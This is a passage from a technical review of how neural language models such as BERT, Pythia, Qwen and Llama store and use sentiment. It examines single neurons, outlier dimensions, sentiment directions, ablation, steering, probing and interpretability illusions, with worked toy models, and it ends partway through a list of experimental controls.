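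Encoders may store less sentiment information at commas than decoders do. A decoder learns to predict the next word at every position, so at the comma in "Jack hates parties," it already needs Jack's attitude to predict that he "avoids" them. BERT's original training rewards predictions at the masked words and, for next-sentence prediction, at [CLS]. Fine-tuning for sentiment rewards only the label at [CLS]. BERT's training therefore puts less direct pressure on it to compute a clause's sentiment at the comma that follows.

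Bidirectional attention also gives an encoder more places to store the result. In "The film was not bad", it could combine "not" and "bad" at "not", "film" or [CLS] as well as at "bad", and keep copies at several of these positions. Ablating any one position might then have little effect even if the model depends on sentiment throughout. Something similar happened in Qwen-7b, where separate patches at the phrases and the punctuation accounted for less than half of the effect of patching both together.

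These experiments would be harder to interpret in an encoder. Patching a comma in a decoder can only affect later positions, so the opinion words before the comma are unchanged. In an encoder, the change can reach every position in the next layer, including those opinion words, and affect [CLS] through them. To measure what the comma itself contributes, researchers would have to hold the other positions fixed, as Tigges and colleagues did with the phrases in their stories.

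Comparing BERT directly with Pythia would also mix up the effect of attention with differences in size, training text and training task. The Ettin suite (2025), a set of paired encoders and decoders, would suit this comparison better, but the four studies above tested only decoders. The comma ablation, which lowered Pythia-2.8b's accuracy by 18 points, would be a good first test. If it lowered a decoder's accuracy by about as much but barely affected its paired encoder, the storage at commas would probably be a product of next-word prediction and one-way attention. If it lowered both models' accuracy equally, the decoder results would be a much better guide to where BERT stores the sentiment of a clause.

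## How few neurons, dimensions or directions carry sentiment

The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues ablated in Pythia combines many neurons. Six years earlier, a study of a different kind of network had reported that a single neuron was nearly enough to classify sentiment.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without sentiment labels. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running state, which here was 4,096 numbers, or units. The network read one byte at a time (in English, usually one letter or space) and used the state to predict the next byte. To classify a review, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the state after the last byte.

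A threshold on a single unit correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDb test reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The difference is about 145 of the 25,000 reviews.

This accuracy is weak evidence of how the unit handles phrases like "not bad at all". Radford and colleagues list older results for comparison, including 88.89 per cent for a bag-of-words system and 91.87 per cent for a classifier based on phrases of up to three words. The unit scored less than half a point higher than the phrase classifier, which can learn "not bad" as a stock expression.

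Radford and colleagues also used the network to write reviews while fixing the unit at +1 or −1. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, so the unit has a causal effect on the text. Its control was incomplete, though, as they note that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences. One of these samples opens with "Great little item".

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) re-examined Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron. Removing the neuron only marginally affected a classifier's ability to detect sentiment, and could even improve it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron. The paper also used adversarial examples to show that the network's final state is particularly sensitive to the end of the text, which fits Radford and colleagues' description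 of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. Such a neuron may give the wrong label to a long negative review with a cheerful last sentence.

### Why many parts can each be enough

Radford and colleagues showed that the neuron is nearly sufficient for a classifier, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it isn't necessary. These findings are compatible because several separate groups of neurons can each be sufficient, in which case none of them is necessary. The same is true of redundant signals in patching.

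A simple model shows how 100 random neurons could match a specialised one. Let *s* be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and suppose each neuron holds a weak, noisy copy of it:

$$x_i = a\,s+\varepsilon_i$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of *n* neurons gives the right label with probability

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)$$

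where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 92.3 per cent, the expression in brackets has to be about 1.43. With 100 neurons, $a/\sigma$ then only needs to be 0.143, which means that each neuron alone would be right about 56 per cent of the time. A state of 4,096 units has room for 40 such groups with no neuron in common. Real neurons share many of their errors, so each would have to be more accurate than this, but none of them would need to look like a sentiment neuron.

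The search method can also make sentiment look more concentrated than it is. Radford and colleagues penalised the classifier by the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$. If a second neuron's activation is always 90 per cent of the first's, so that $x_2=0.9\,x_1$, the classifier's score depends only on $w_1+0.9\,w_2$. The penalty for any given score is smallest when all the weight is on $x_1$, so the second neuron gets a weight of zero although it is just as informative. A penalty on squared weights would have divided the weight between the two.

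Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied this question in BERT-base and XLNet-base. BERT-base has 13 layers, counting the embeddings, of 768 neurons each. They combined both penalties when ranking neurons, and counted a neuron as redundant if it duplicates others or is irrelevant to the task. Removing either kind leaves accuracy intact, but sentiment is distributed if the removed neurons are duplicates and concentrated in the remaining neurons if they are irrelevant. To tell which is the case, researchers also have to train a new classifier on only the removed neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment with 100 random neurons comes close to this test, and its result favours duplication.

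### Single coordinates in fine-tuned transformers

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, looked for something similar in transformers. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose variance across sentences is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight models on SST-2 and other tasks, took each sentence's vector from the last layer, and classified it with a threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance. They then tried every other coordinate. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 in per cent, averaged over four training runs.

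| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 91.86 | 77.58 | 91.37 |
| ALBERT (encoder) | 91.90 | 84.32 | 91.69 |
| DistilBERT (encoder) | 90.14 | 54.39 | 89.42 |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 94.35 | 63.85 | 93.26 |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | 91.77 | 91.69 | 91.43 |
| Pythia-70M (decoder) | 87.30 | 72.62 | 76.03 |
| Pythia-160M (decoder) | 89.25 | 86.64 | 87.23 |
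| Pythia-410M (decoder) | 94.53 | 92.19 | 94.53 |

(For GPT-2, the "best" coordinate scores below the highest-variance one, so the last two columns can't come from exactly the same procedure.)

In GPT-2, the highest-variance coordinate alone works nearly as well as the full model. BERT and RoBERTa also have a coordinate that works about as well, but it isn't the one with the highest variance. Pythia-70M is the only model in which every coordinate falls far short of the full model.

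Fine-tuning trains the last layer to separate the two labels. If positive sentences end up tightly clustered around one point and negative sentences around another, any coordinate on which the two points clearly differ will be enough to tell them apart, and there may be many such coordinates. Rudman and colleagues counted 2 outlier dimensions in BERT before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards, across all tasks and runs, and found that several coordinates could do the same task. BERT's last layer therefore seems to encode the label redundantly, in which case no single coordinate would be necessary.

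The coordinates are not specific to sentiment either. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning on every task. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, thresholding the highest-variance coordinate scored 85.90 per cent, compared with 87.80 for the full model. These dimensions seem to hold whichever label the model is trained to give. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value of one coordinate drives the model's decisions, but thresholding only shows that the coordinate contains the label. They cite earlier studies in which ablating outlier dimensions greatly reduced performance. This is evidence that the model uses those dimensions, but removing a coordinate with such high variance might disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the label.

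### Skill neurons in RoBERTa

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, searched inside the MLP blocks of RoBERTa-base. Each of its 12 blocks computes 3,072 intermediate values, which Wang and colleagues call neurons, before adding its output to the residual stream.

The researchers froze the model's weights and trained 127 vectors, called soft prompts, which were placed before the review so that the model would fill a masked position with "Positive" or "Negative". For each neuron, they recorded the average activation at each soft prompt and used it as a threshold between the labels. They scored the neuron by its accuracy at its best prompt position, averaged over five training runs.

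The best neuron scored 91.6 per cent on SST-2, compared with 91.8 for the whole prompted model, and 92.0 per cent on IMDb, compared with 91.6. The apparent lead on IMDb means little, because the search covered about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and prompt position and, by the paper's definition, the best neuron's score comes from the same data used to pick it.

Most of a single neuron's ability to classify sentiment seems to come from pre-training. With random vectors in place of the trained prompts, the best neuron still scored 78.1 per cent on SST-2 and 76.7 per cent on IMDb. In a model with random weights, the best neuron scored 52.8 and 58.0 per cent.

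To test whether RoBERTa uses these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons' activations. Accuracy fell much more than when they added the same noise to randomly chosen neurons. On a dataset of tweets, noise in the neurons that ranked highest on SST-2 or IMDb also reduced accuracy more than noise in those that ranked highest on unrelated tasks. This is some of the best causal evidence from an encoder, since the researchers altered sentiment-related activations and measured the effect on the model's labels. But it doesn't show that these neurons are necessary, because noise in a neuron with a strong influence on the output can push the label the wrong way even when other neurons encode the correct one.

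The study also tested whether a small set of neurons is sufficient. In the top nine layers, the researchers kept the best 2 per cent of neurons active, about 550, and froze the others at their average values. They then trained new prompts for this reduced model. Accuracy was 89.3 per cent on SST-2 and 87.6 on IMDb, a loss of 2.5 and 4 points. So these 550 neurons, together with the attention heads and the first three layers, were enough to preserve most of the accuracy. A single neuron can score 91.6 per cent, more than the reduced model, because it received its input from the complete network below it. Its score therefore reflects what thousands of other neurons had already computed.

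Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons do not simply respond to keywords, citing the words most closely related to the top SST-2 neuron, which they say express no sentiment. Yet the words least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all of which would suit a bad review. They measured the neuron's accuracy at the soft prompts, where attention can bring in information from the whole sentence, so the neuron could reflect a count of opinion words made in earlier layers without responding strongly to any one of them.

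### One direction for the average, many for the individual pairs

A single direction might capture sentiment even if many neurons carry it. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether one direction is enough in three decoders of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

The researchers had GPT-4o write texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, and the texts described both in four tones (for example formal and casual) and for four audiences (for example specialists and children). For each event and style, they subtracted the bad outcome's activation from the good outcome's. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction and tested it on 33 other events.

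The average difference on the new events was almost parallel to the shared direction, with a median cosine between 0.953 and 0.975. But this direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

Four invented differences, with the first coordinate as the shared direction, show how both results can hold:

$$(2,4,0),\quad (2,-4,0),\quad (2,0,4),\quad (2,0,-4)$$

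Each of the four vectors has a squared length of 20, and the shared direction contributes 4 of that, or 20 per cent. But their average is (2, 0, 0), which lies exactly along the shared direction because the other parts cancel.

In real data the cancellation is incomplete. If each difference has a part of length *a* along the shared direction and a part of length *b* in some independent direction at right angles to it, the average of *n* differences typically has a cosine of about

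$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2/n}}$$

with the shared direction. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, this gives 0.94 with 33 differences and 0.985 with 132. Du and colleagues averaged over 33 events in four styles each, which makes 132 differences, though those from the same event are unlikely to be independent. Their cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 are about what one would expect even though 70 to 83 per cent of each squared difference lies elsewhere. The high cosine is therefore strong evidence of a consistent direction, but weak evidence that little else differs between the two texts.

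After removing the shared direction, the researchers could still tell which style a difference came from more accurately than with shuffled labels, so the remainder contains information about tone and audience. Tone itself should largely cancel, since both texts in a pair share it, but its effect on how good and bad news is expressed remains. For example, the formal version of the restaurant story complains of inadequate communication, and the casual one of a confusing message. Decoding doesn't show that tone and audience make up most of the remainder. As with Billa's pairs in BERT, the rest isn't necessarily missed sentiment either, since two outcomes of the same event also differ in their facts.

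A steering experiment on Llama supports this distinction. Du and colleagues took a tone direction, removed any component along the shared sentiment direction, and added the result to the model's activations while it wrote a sentence. A GPT-4o judge preferred the steered sentence for the target tone in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, and 98.7 per cent of the steered sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome. However, the prompt stated that outcome, which made it easier to preserve. The added vector was also large. By the paper's formula, it was about 78 per cent as long as the activation, if the Llama model has the usual 4,096 coordinates.

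Specific emotions need more than one direction. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B arrange emotions roughly by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited), but that the variation was spread over about 17 dimensions in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral. These numbers are close to the maximum possible, which is 19 for the 20 emotions analysed in Gemma and 15 for the 16 in Mistral. The method favours high values because it measures the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier can tell them apart. In Gemma the average accuracy was above 90 per cent in every layer, so most emotions were almost equally far from each other, and equally distant points take up as many dimensions as possible.

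### Removing a valence axis

Ablating a sentiment direction tests whether a model needs it. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a valence axis without using positive or negative labels. He wrote about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. He then removed this axis from three decoders at every layer and token position.

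| Model | SST-2 accuracy before (%) | After removing the axis (%) | Drop (points) | Average drop for random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96 | 82.45 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40 | 68.58 | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61 | 50.46 | 37.2 | 0.08 |

The 37.2-point drop in Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence of necessity than its size suggests, because Radwan measured accuracy with a logistic regression rather than from the model's own answers. Radwan trained the regression on unaltered activations and applied it without retraining to the altered ones, so its accuracy could collapse even if plenty of sentiment information remained.

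Suppose positive reviews average 11 along the axis and negative ones 9, and the classifier's score is this value minus 10, plus contributions from other directions. Radwan's ablation sets the value to zero. Every review's score is then −10 plus the other contributions, so the classifier labels nearly all reviews negative, whatever the other directions contain. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would be about 50 per cent, as it was for Qwen3-8B. Setting the value to its average (here 10), as Tigges and colleagues did in Pythia, would let the other contributions determine the label. Retraining the classifier after the ablation would also avoid the problem. A random direction is a weak control for this, because activations usually have only a small component along it, so removing it barely shifts the score.

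Radwan's steering results are another reason for caution. Adding the axis during generation changed the sentiment of the text in Llama and Mistral, but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma. Yet the two largest ablation effects were in Qwen models. The table may therefore reflect the added classifier more than how Qwen itself judges a review.

### Emotion vectors and a supervised direction

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (a paper for a November 2026 workshop), Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model's own scores for "positive" and "negative". They extracted directions for eight emotions from Reddit comments in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They also fitted one mean-difference direction for sentiment on labelled film reviews and another on labelled tweets.

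The directions found by the two approaches overlap. The eight emotion directions span a space of at most seven dimensions, which contained 41 to 67 per cent of the squared length of the sentiment direction, compared with about 1 per cent or less for random seven-dimensional spaces. The supervised direction had the largest effect on the models' answers in every steering test. On SST-2, a push along it of 5 per cent of the activation's length changed the 3B model's log-probability margin by 2.33. The same push along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions changed it by 1.21, after a correction for variation common to neutral text. The largest effect among 50 random directions was 0.47. On tweets, the emotion direction had almost as large an effect as the supervised one (1.21 compared with 1.31).

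Removing the entire emotion space at one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing a random space of the same dimension lowered it by less than a point. But the emotion spaces held 4.66 and 8.10 per cent of the activation's squared length, and the random spaces only 0.77 and 0.35 per cent. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal until both changes were equally large. It then lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removal did. On SST-2 the difference was about 0.6 points in both models, and no effect there was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

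These small losses don't show that the models can do without the emotion space, because the scaled-down removal leaves most of it in place. Removing a fraction $\beta$ of a component changes the squared length by $\beta^2$ times as much as removing all of it. The average figures therefore imply

$$\beta\approx\sqrt{0.77/4.66}\approx0.41\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta\approx\sqrt{0.35/8.10}\approx0.21$$

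for the smaller and larger model. The matched test asks whether a small change does more harm along emotion directions than along random ones. Necessity requires full removal, with a control that disturbs the activation just as much.

One comparison in the same study comes close to such a control. In both models, a single component accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance in neutral text, and the researchers also built emotion spaces with this component removed. For the 3B model on SST-2, this correction barely changed how much of the sentiment direction the emotion space contained (40.9 per cent before, 40.5 per cent after). But removing the uncorrected space lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, while removing the corrected one lowered it by 0.33, or 2 sentences out of 600. Most of the loss on SST-2 therefore probably came from disturbing a component present in all text. On tweets, removing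 the corrected space still lowered the same model's accuracy by 7 points, so that loss is much more likely to reflect sentiment.

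## Why readable information and causal use come apart

Khan and colleagues removed an emotion space that overlapped substantially with the sentiment direction, but this barely affected how their larger Qwen model labelled film reviews. A model does not necessarily use everything that a probe can read from it. Even a model with only two numbers can store sentiment without using it, or depend on a copy of it that appears unnecessary.

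### A model with two coordinates

Let *s* be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, with equal numbers of each. The model stores two noisy copies of it:

$$x_1=s+\varepsilon_1,\qquad x_2=s+\varepsilon_2$$

The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. In version A the output is $y=x_1$, and in version B it is $y=x_1+x_2$. Both versions predict "positive" when *y* is above zero, so *y* corresponds to the logit difference. Ablating a coordinate sets it to its average, 0.

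A probe on one coordinate is right with probability $\Phi(1/0.5)$, or 97.7 per cent. The sum of the two coordinates has a mean of +2 or −2 and a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2}\approx0.71$, so its sign is right with probability $\Phi(2.83)$, or 99.8 per cent.

| Accuracy (%) | Version A: output reads $x_1$ | Version B: output reads $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on $x_1$ | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Probe on $x_2$ | 97.7 | 97.7 |
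| Model, intact | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| Model, $x_1$ ablated | 50.0 | 97.7 |
| Model, $x_2$ ablated | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Model, both ablated | 50.0 | 50.0 |

In version A, a probe can read sentiment from $x_2$ even though $x_2$ has no connection to the output. The two versions have identical activations, so no probe can tell them apart. A BERT classifier resembles version A after its last layer, where only [CLS] affects the label but a probe could presumably still read negative sentiment at the position of "terrible".

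In version B, ablating either coordinate reduces performance by only about 2 points. Someone who ablated them one at a time might conclude that the model needs neither, although it has no other source of sentiment. The logit difference shows the model's reliance on each coordinate more clearly, because its average size halves from 2 to 1 when one is ablated. On this measure, the two separate effects add up to the joint effect, as they did when Tigges and colleagues patched phrases and punctuation in Pythia-2.8b.

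### Probing and steering the same model

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared probing with steering in MDLM, a masked diffusion language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. To generate text, MDLM starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps. It works on all positions at once, so its task is more like BERT's than GPT-2's.

They masked half of each of 2,000 IMDb reviews in three ways, averaged the token vectors at every layer and fitted logistic regression probes. For steering, they used sparse autoencoders to pick 50 features per layer that differed between positive and negative reviews. While the model wrote text, they shifted these features, and they recorded the share of positive texts. The swing is the difference in that share between the two ends of the steering range.

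| Layers steered | Average probe accuracy (%) | Highest share positive (%) | Lowest share positive (%) | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 1.8 | 74.2 |
| 7–9 | 84.4 | 70.5 | 0.2 | 70.3 |
| 8–10 | 84.4 | 63.3 | 1.2 | 62.1 |
| 9–11 | 84.3 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 59.8 |

Probe accuracy peaked at 84.7 per cent at layer 8, while steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. Accuracy hardly differs between these layers, although Zhou and colleagues call the dissociation "stark". The second column averages the paper's figures for each group of three layers. These averages vary by about one point, and the sampling error for 2,000 reviews is about 0.8 points. The table is better evidence that steering weakens with depth while readability stays nearly constant. Steering at any of the four groups could make almost every text negative, so the groups differ mainly in how often steering could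 make the text positive.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to distance from the output. They argue that a change at layer 5 passes through more later layers, which amplify it. Their own results for SEDD, a second diffusion model, are hard to reconcile with this. SEDD has the same 12-layer architecture and training text as MDLM and differs only in its loss function. If distance were the main cause, SEDD would also respond best to early steering, but its swing was 38.8 points at layers 5 to 7 and 90.8 at layers 8 to 10. Since the effect reverses while the number of remaining layers stays the same, what those layers do with the change must matter more than how many there are.

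They conclude that the loss function decides whether probing and steering disagree. The larger models in the study, Dream and LLaDA, also make this doubtful. Both use the same type of loss as MDLM, yet MDLM is the only one of the four models with a clear mismatch. In Dream, layer 17 had the highest probe accuracy, and they also chose it for sentiment after comparing steering results. In LLaDA, layer 26 of 32 had the largest steering effect, and its probe accuracy of 98.0 per cent was only 0.1 points below the peak at layer 23.

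Steering would be a poor measure of natural use even if the layers had agreed. Let *g* be the change in the logit difference per unit of movement along a direction *d* at some layer. For small changes,

$$\text{steering effect}\approx \epsilon\,g,\qquad \text{natural effect}\approx (a_+-a_-)\,g$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the push and $a_+$ and $a_-$ are the values of $h\cdot d$ for a positive and a negative review. If the two reviews have the same value along *d*, the natural effect is zero, but steering can still be powerful. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each push to the average difference between positive and negative reviews. Their range still covers six times that difference. And because the model writes in many steps, a positive word that steering produces early on becomes input to later steps, so the swing reflects more than one pass through the layers.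 It also concerns writing positive text, whereas the probes read the sentiment of existing reviews.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied the related contrast between pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B-it, a 42-layer decoder. They asked the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 to maximise its points, but attached a stated amount of pain or pleasure to one of the options. The model almost always avoided option 3 when it came with pain, so this wording affected its choices.

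Bianco and Shiller's linear probe on the last token separated pain from pleasure perfectly from the first two layers onwards. This was almost inevitable, because they scored the probe on the same 36 prompts they had fitted it to, and each activation has 3,584 coordinates. The prompts pair each of 18 intensities (ten numbers and eight phrases) with "pain" and with "pleasure". Since that one word tells the two kinds of prompt apart, a working word-count baseline should have an AUROC of 1. Theirs scored 0.259, or 0.741 with the labels reversed, which makes it hard to interpret.

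The interventions had much smaller effects than one might expect from the perfect probe. At layer 15, replacing the last token's whole vector with the average for pain or pleasure did not change the model's preference for "2" over "3", which stayed at a logit difference of 1.25. Removing only the pain–pleasure direction lowered it by 0.125. Adding a vector of length 200 along this direction raised the preference by 0.94, while adding one of the same length along the direction that favours "2" over "3" in the output layer raised it by 49.81. At layer 13, adding the pain–pleasure vector lowered the preference.

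A plausible explanation is that the 26 layers after layer 15 can still attend to the word "pain" at its own position. The last token would then carry a readable copy that the choice does not depend on, like $x_2$ in version A. But the evidence for this is weak, because the paper reports the same minimum, maximum and average for the overwriting test, which may have covered a single prompt or a set with no variation in the outcome.

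### Where the two methods agree

In Llama 3.2 1B, probing and intervention identify the same layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* tested the model on short descriptions of events, each with one of 13 emotions. Probe accuracy at the last token stopped improving at layer 10 of 16. The researchers then set the attention output at that token to zero or replaced it with a random vector of the same length. This did the most damage around layers 9 to 11 and hardly changed the answers above that range.

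Two further results support this. Layer 9 is the first layer in which the last token attends strongly to emotional words in the description. On a different task with similar syntax, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers aren't simply the most fragile part of the model.

The two methods probably agree because both are applied to the last token. Information about emotion has to reach that token through attention. Until it does, a probe there can't read it and the model can't use it there for the answer. If most of the transfer happens in a few layers, both methods must therefore identify those layers. In MDLM, by contrast, the probes averaged over all tokens, so they did not depend on this transfer.

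Layer 10 is also only an approximate location, because each intervention covered three or five adjacent layers. A simple nonlinear probe did noticeably better than the linear one in the early layers, so some information about emotion was available earlier than the linear probe showed. The analysis included only descriptions that the model had labelled correctly, on a task where its accuracy was around 40 per cent. An agreement found on these cases may not hold for harder ones.

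### Unneeded information and hidden backups

Models can learn to represent a property that their task never requires. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this for grammar in recurrent networks and in simpler models that add up word vectors. They trained some models on natural language inference using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help in choosing a label. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed all of them for tense.

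With one type of recurrent network, the probe identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy in identifying whether the subject was singular or plural was 78.8 and 79.5 per cent. Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 and 64 per cent, still above chance and almost equal for the two kinds of training.

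They found the same in an artificial task where the model only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, after the first letter, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, so spare capacity may be one reason models keep it.

These experiments did not involve transformers or sentiment. A comparable test would fine-tune BERT to recognise the topic of reviews that are all positive, and then probe it for sentiment. If the probe were as accurate as after ordinary topic training, readable sentiment in BERT would be weak evidence of what it had been fine-tuned to do. A sentiment classifier must represent sentiment somewhere, but it might also retain copies in layers or positions that do not affect the label.

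Readability may still hint at causal use. Belinkov's review cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models' predictions tended to be consistent with a property when a probe could extract it easily. However, it also cites Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who randomised the weights of chosen layers before fine-tuning and found that the layers with the best probing results were not always those that mattered for the task.

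Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by making a useful component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements. They separated two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the answer's score when all other parts keep their original outputs. The total effect also includes how later layers respond:

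$$\text{total effect}=\text{direct effect}+\text{response of later layers}$$

In one example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer after attention layer 18 was removed. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, such responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If removing one of these layers directly lowers the score by 10, an ordinary ablation would show a drop of only about 3.

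To include this in the two-coordinate model, suppose version C reads $x_1$ but switches to $x_2$ if $x_1$ is missing. Ablating $x_1$ then leaves both the accuracy and the average logit difference unchanged, so even the more sensitive logit difference, which reveals the redundancy in version B, does not reveal it in C. Measuring the contribution of $x_2$ still distinguishes the two, because ablating $x_1$ leaves that contribution unchanged in B but raises it from zero in C.

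McGrath and colleagues demonstrated compensation in how models handle facts, not sentiment. The closest result for sentiment is the large joint effect of patching phrases and punctuation in Qwen-7b. A backup mechanism could cause this, but so could any strongly nonlinear combination of the two signals.

### Interventions that succeed in the wrong place

A patch can change the output in the predicted way without acting on anything the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* It can occur when a researcher patches along a direction that combines two unrelated ones. The activation along the first differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that the activation along it is the same for both inputs.

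For a concrete case, ignore the errors in the toy model and suppose that the output is

$$y=x_1+2x_3$$

with $x_3=0$ for every review. A component contains $x_2$, which carries the label but isn't connected to the output, and the dormant $x_3$. For a negative review, $(x_2,x_3)=(-1,0)$ and $y=-1$. For a positive review, $(x_2,x_3)=(1,0)$ and $y=1$.

Swapping the whole component from the positive review into the negative one changes only $x_2$, so *y* stays at −1. Now swap only the value along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two reviews differ by $2/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$ along *v*, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$:

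$$(x_2,x_3)=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1),\qquad y=-1+2=1$$

The negative review now produces exactly the same output as the positive one, even though the component does not normally affect the model's answer. The patch activates $x_3$ through the difference in $x_2$.

An MLP block can contain readable information that the model doesn't use. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps each MLP's 3,072 intermediate values to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on what the block adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing. They also found a direction in the residual stream that seemed to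 play the same role, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses the residual stream direction.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion for names and facts, not sentiment, but their warning applies to the DAS directions of Tigges and colleagues. An illusion is less likely there, partly because Tigges and colleagues worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less common. The effect sizes in GPT-2 small also make it less likely, since swapping only the sentiment direction moved the logit difference less than swapping the full activations did. In the invented example, the misleading direction has a larger effect than the whole component that contains it. The same pattern in GPT-2 small would have been a clear warning sign, though its absence doesn't rule out an illusion.

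Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply to the argument about illusions in 2024, so the diagnosis is not settled. An unconnected part doesn't by itself make a direction false, because the average difference between positive and negative reviews will usually include some variation that later layers do not use, even if the rest drives the label. The important test is whether the connected part differs between natural inputs and still has an effect when patched alone.

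Changing a model's weights raises the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder, seemed to store 652 facts with where they could edit those facts. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores clean activations at one place at a time. They edited each fact with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a chosen MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer.

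At layer 6, the strength of the tracing result correlated at −0.13 with the success of the edit. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits achieved on average over 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the explained variation probably reflects failures in the last layer. More importantly, editing worked even in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

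Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of the kind ROME makes, so an edit, like patching, can work by activating a dormant pathway. Zhou and colleagues could make nearly all of MDLM's text negative by steering any one group of layers, so success at one group is weak evidence that the model normally determines sentiment there.

### What would show that sentiment is used at layer L

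The claim needs a precise meaning first, because the residual stream carries information past a layer whether or not the layer uses it. If we change sentiment in the running total at layer *L*, any later layer might be responsible for the effect on the label. To test layer *L* itself, we can change its input but leave the running total alone. Let $F_L$ be everything that the layer's attention and MLP blocks add. In a normal run,

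$$h^L=h^{L-1}+F_L(h^{L-1})$$

In the test, $\tilde h^{L-1}$ is the same vector with its value along the sentiment direction taken from a review with the opposite label:

$$h^L_{\text{test}}=h^{L-1}+F_L(\tilde h^{L-1})$$

Later layers then still receive the original sentiment through the first term. If the logit difference moves towards the other review's answer, layer *L* has read the sentiment value and passed on its effect. (In BERT, the rescaling after each addition stays in place, and the test changes only the input to the layer's blocks.)

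A convincing result would also need the following controls:

- Researchers fit the direction on one set of reviews and test it on another, at a stated token position. There, a probe should beat both a word count and the same probe on a network with random weights. The test set should include sentences such as "not bad at all", or the direction may only reflect opinion words.
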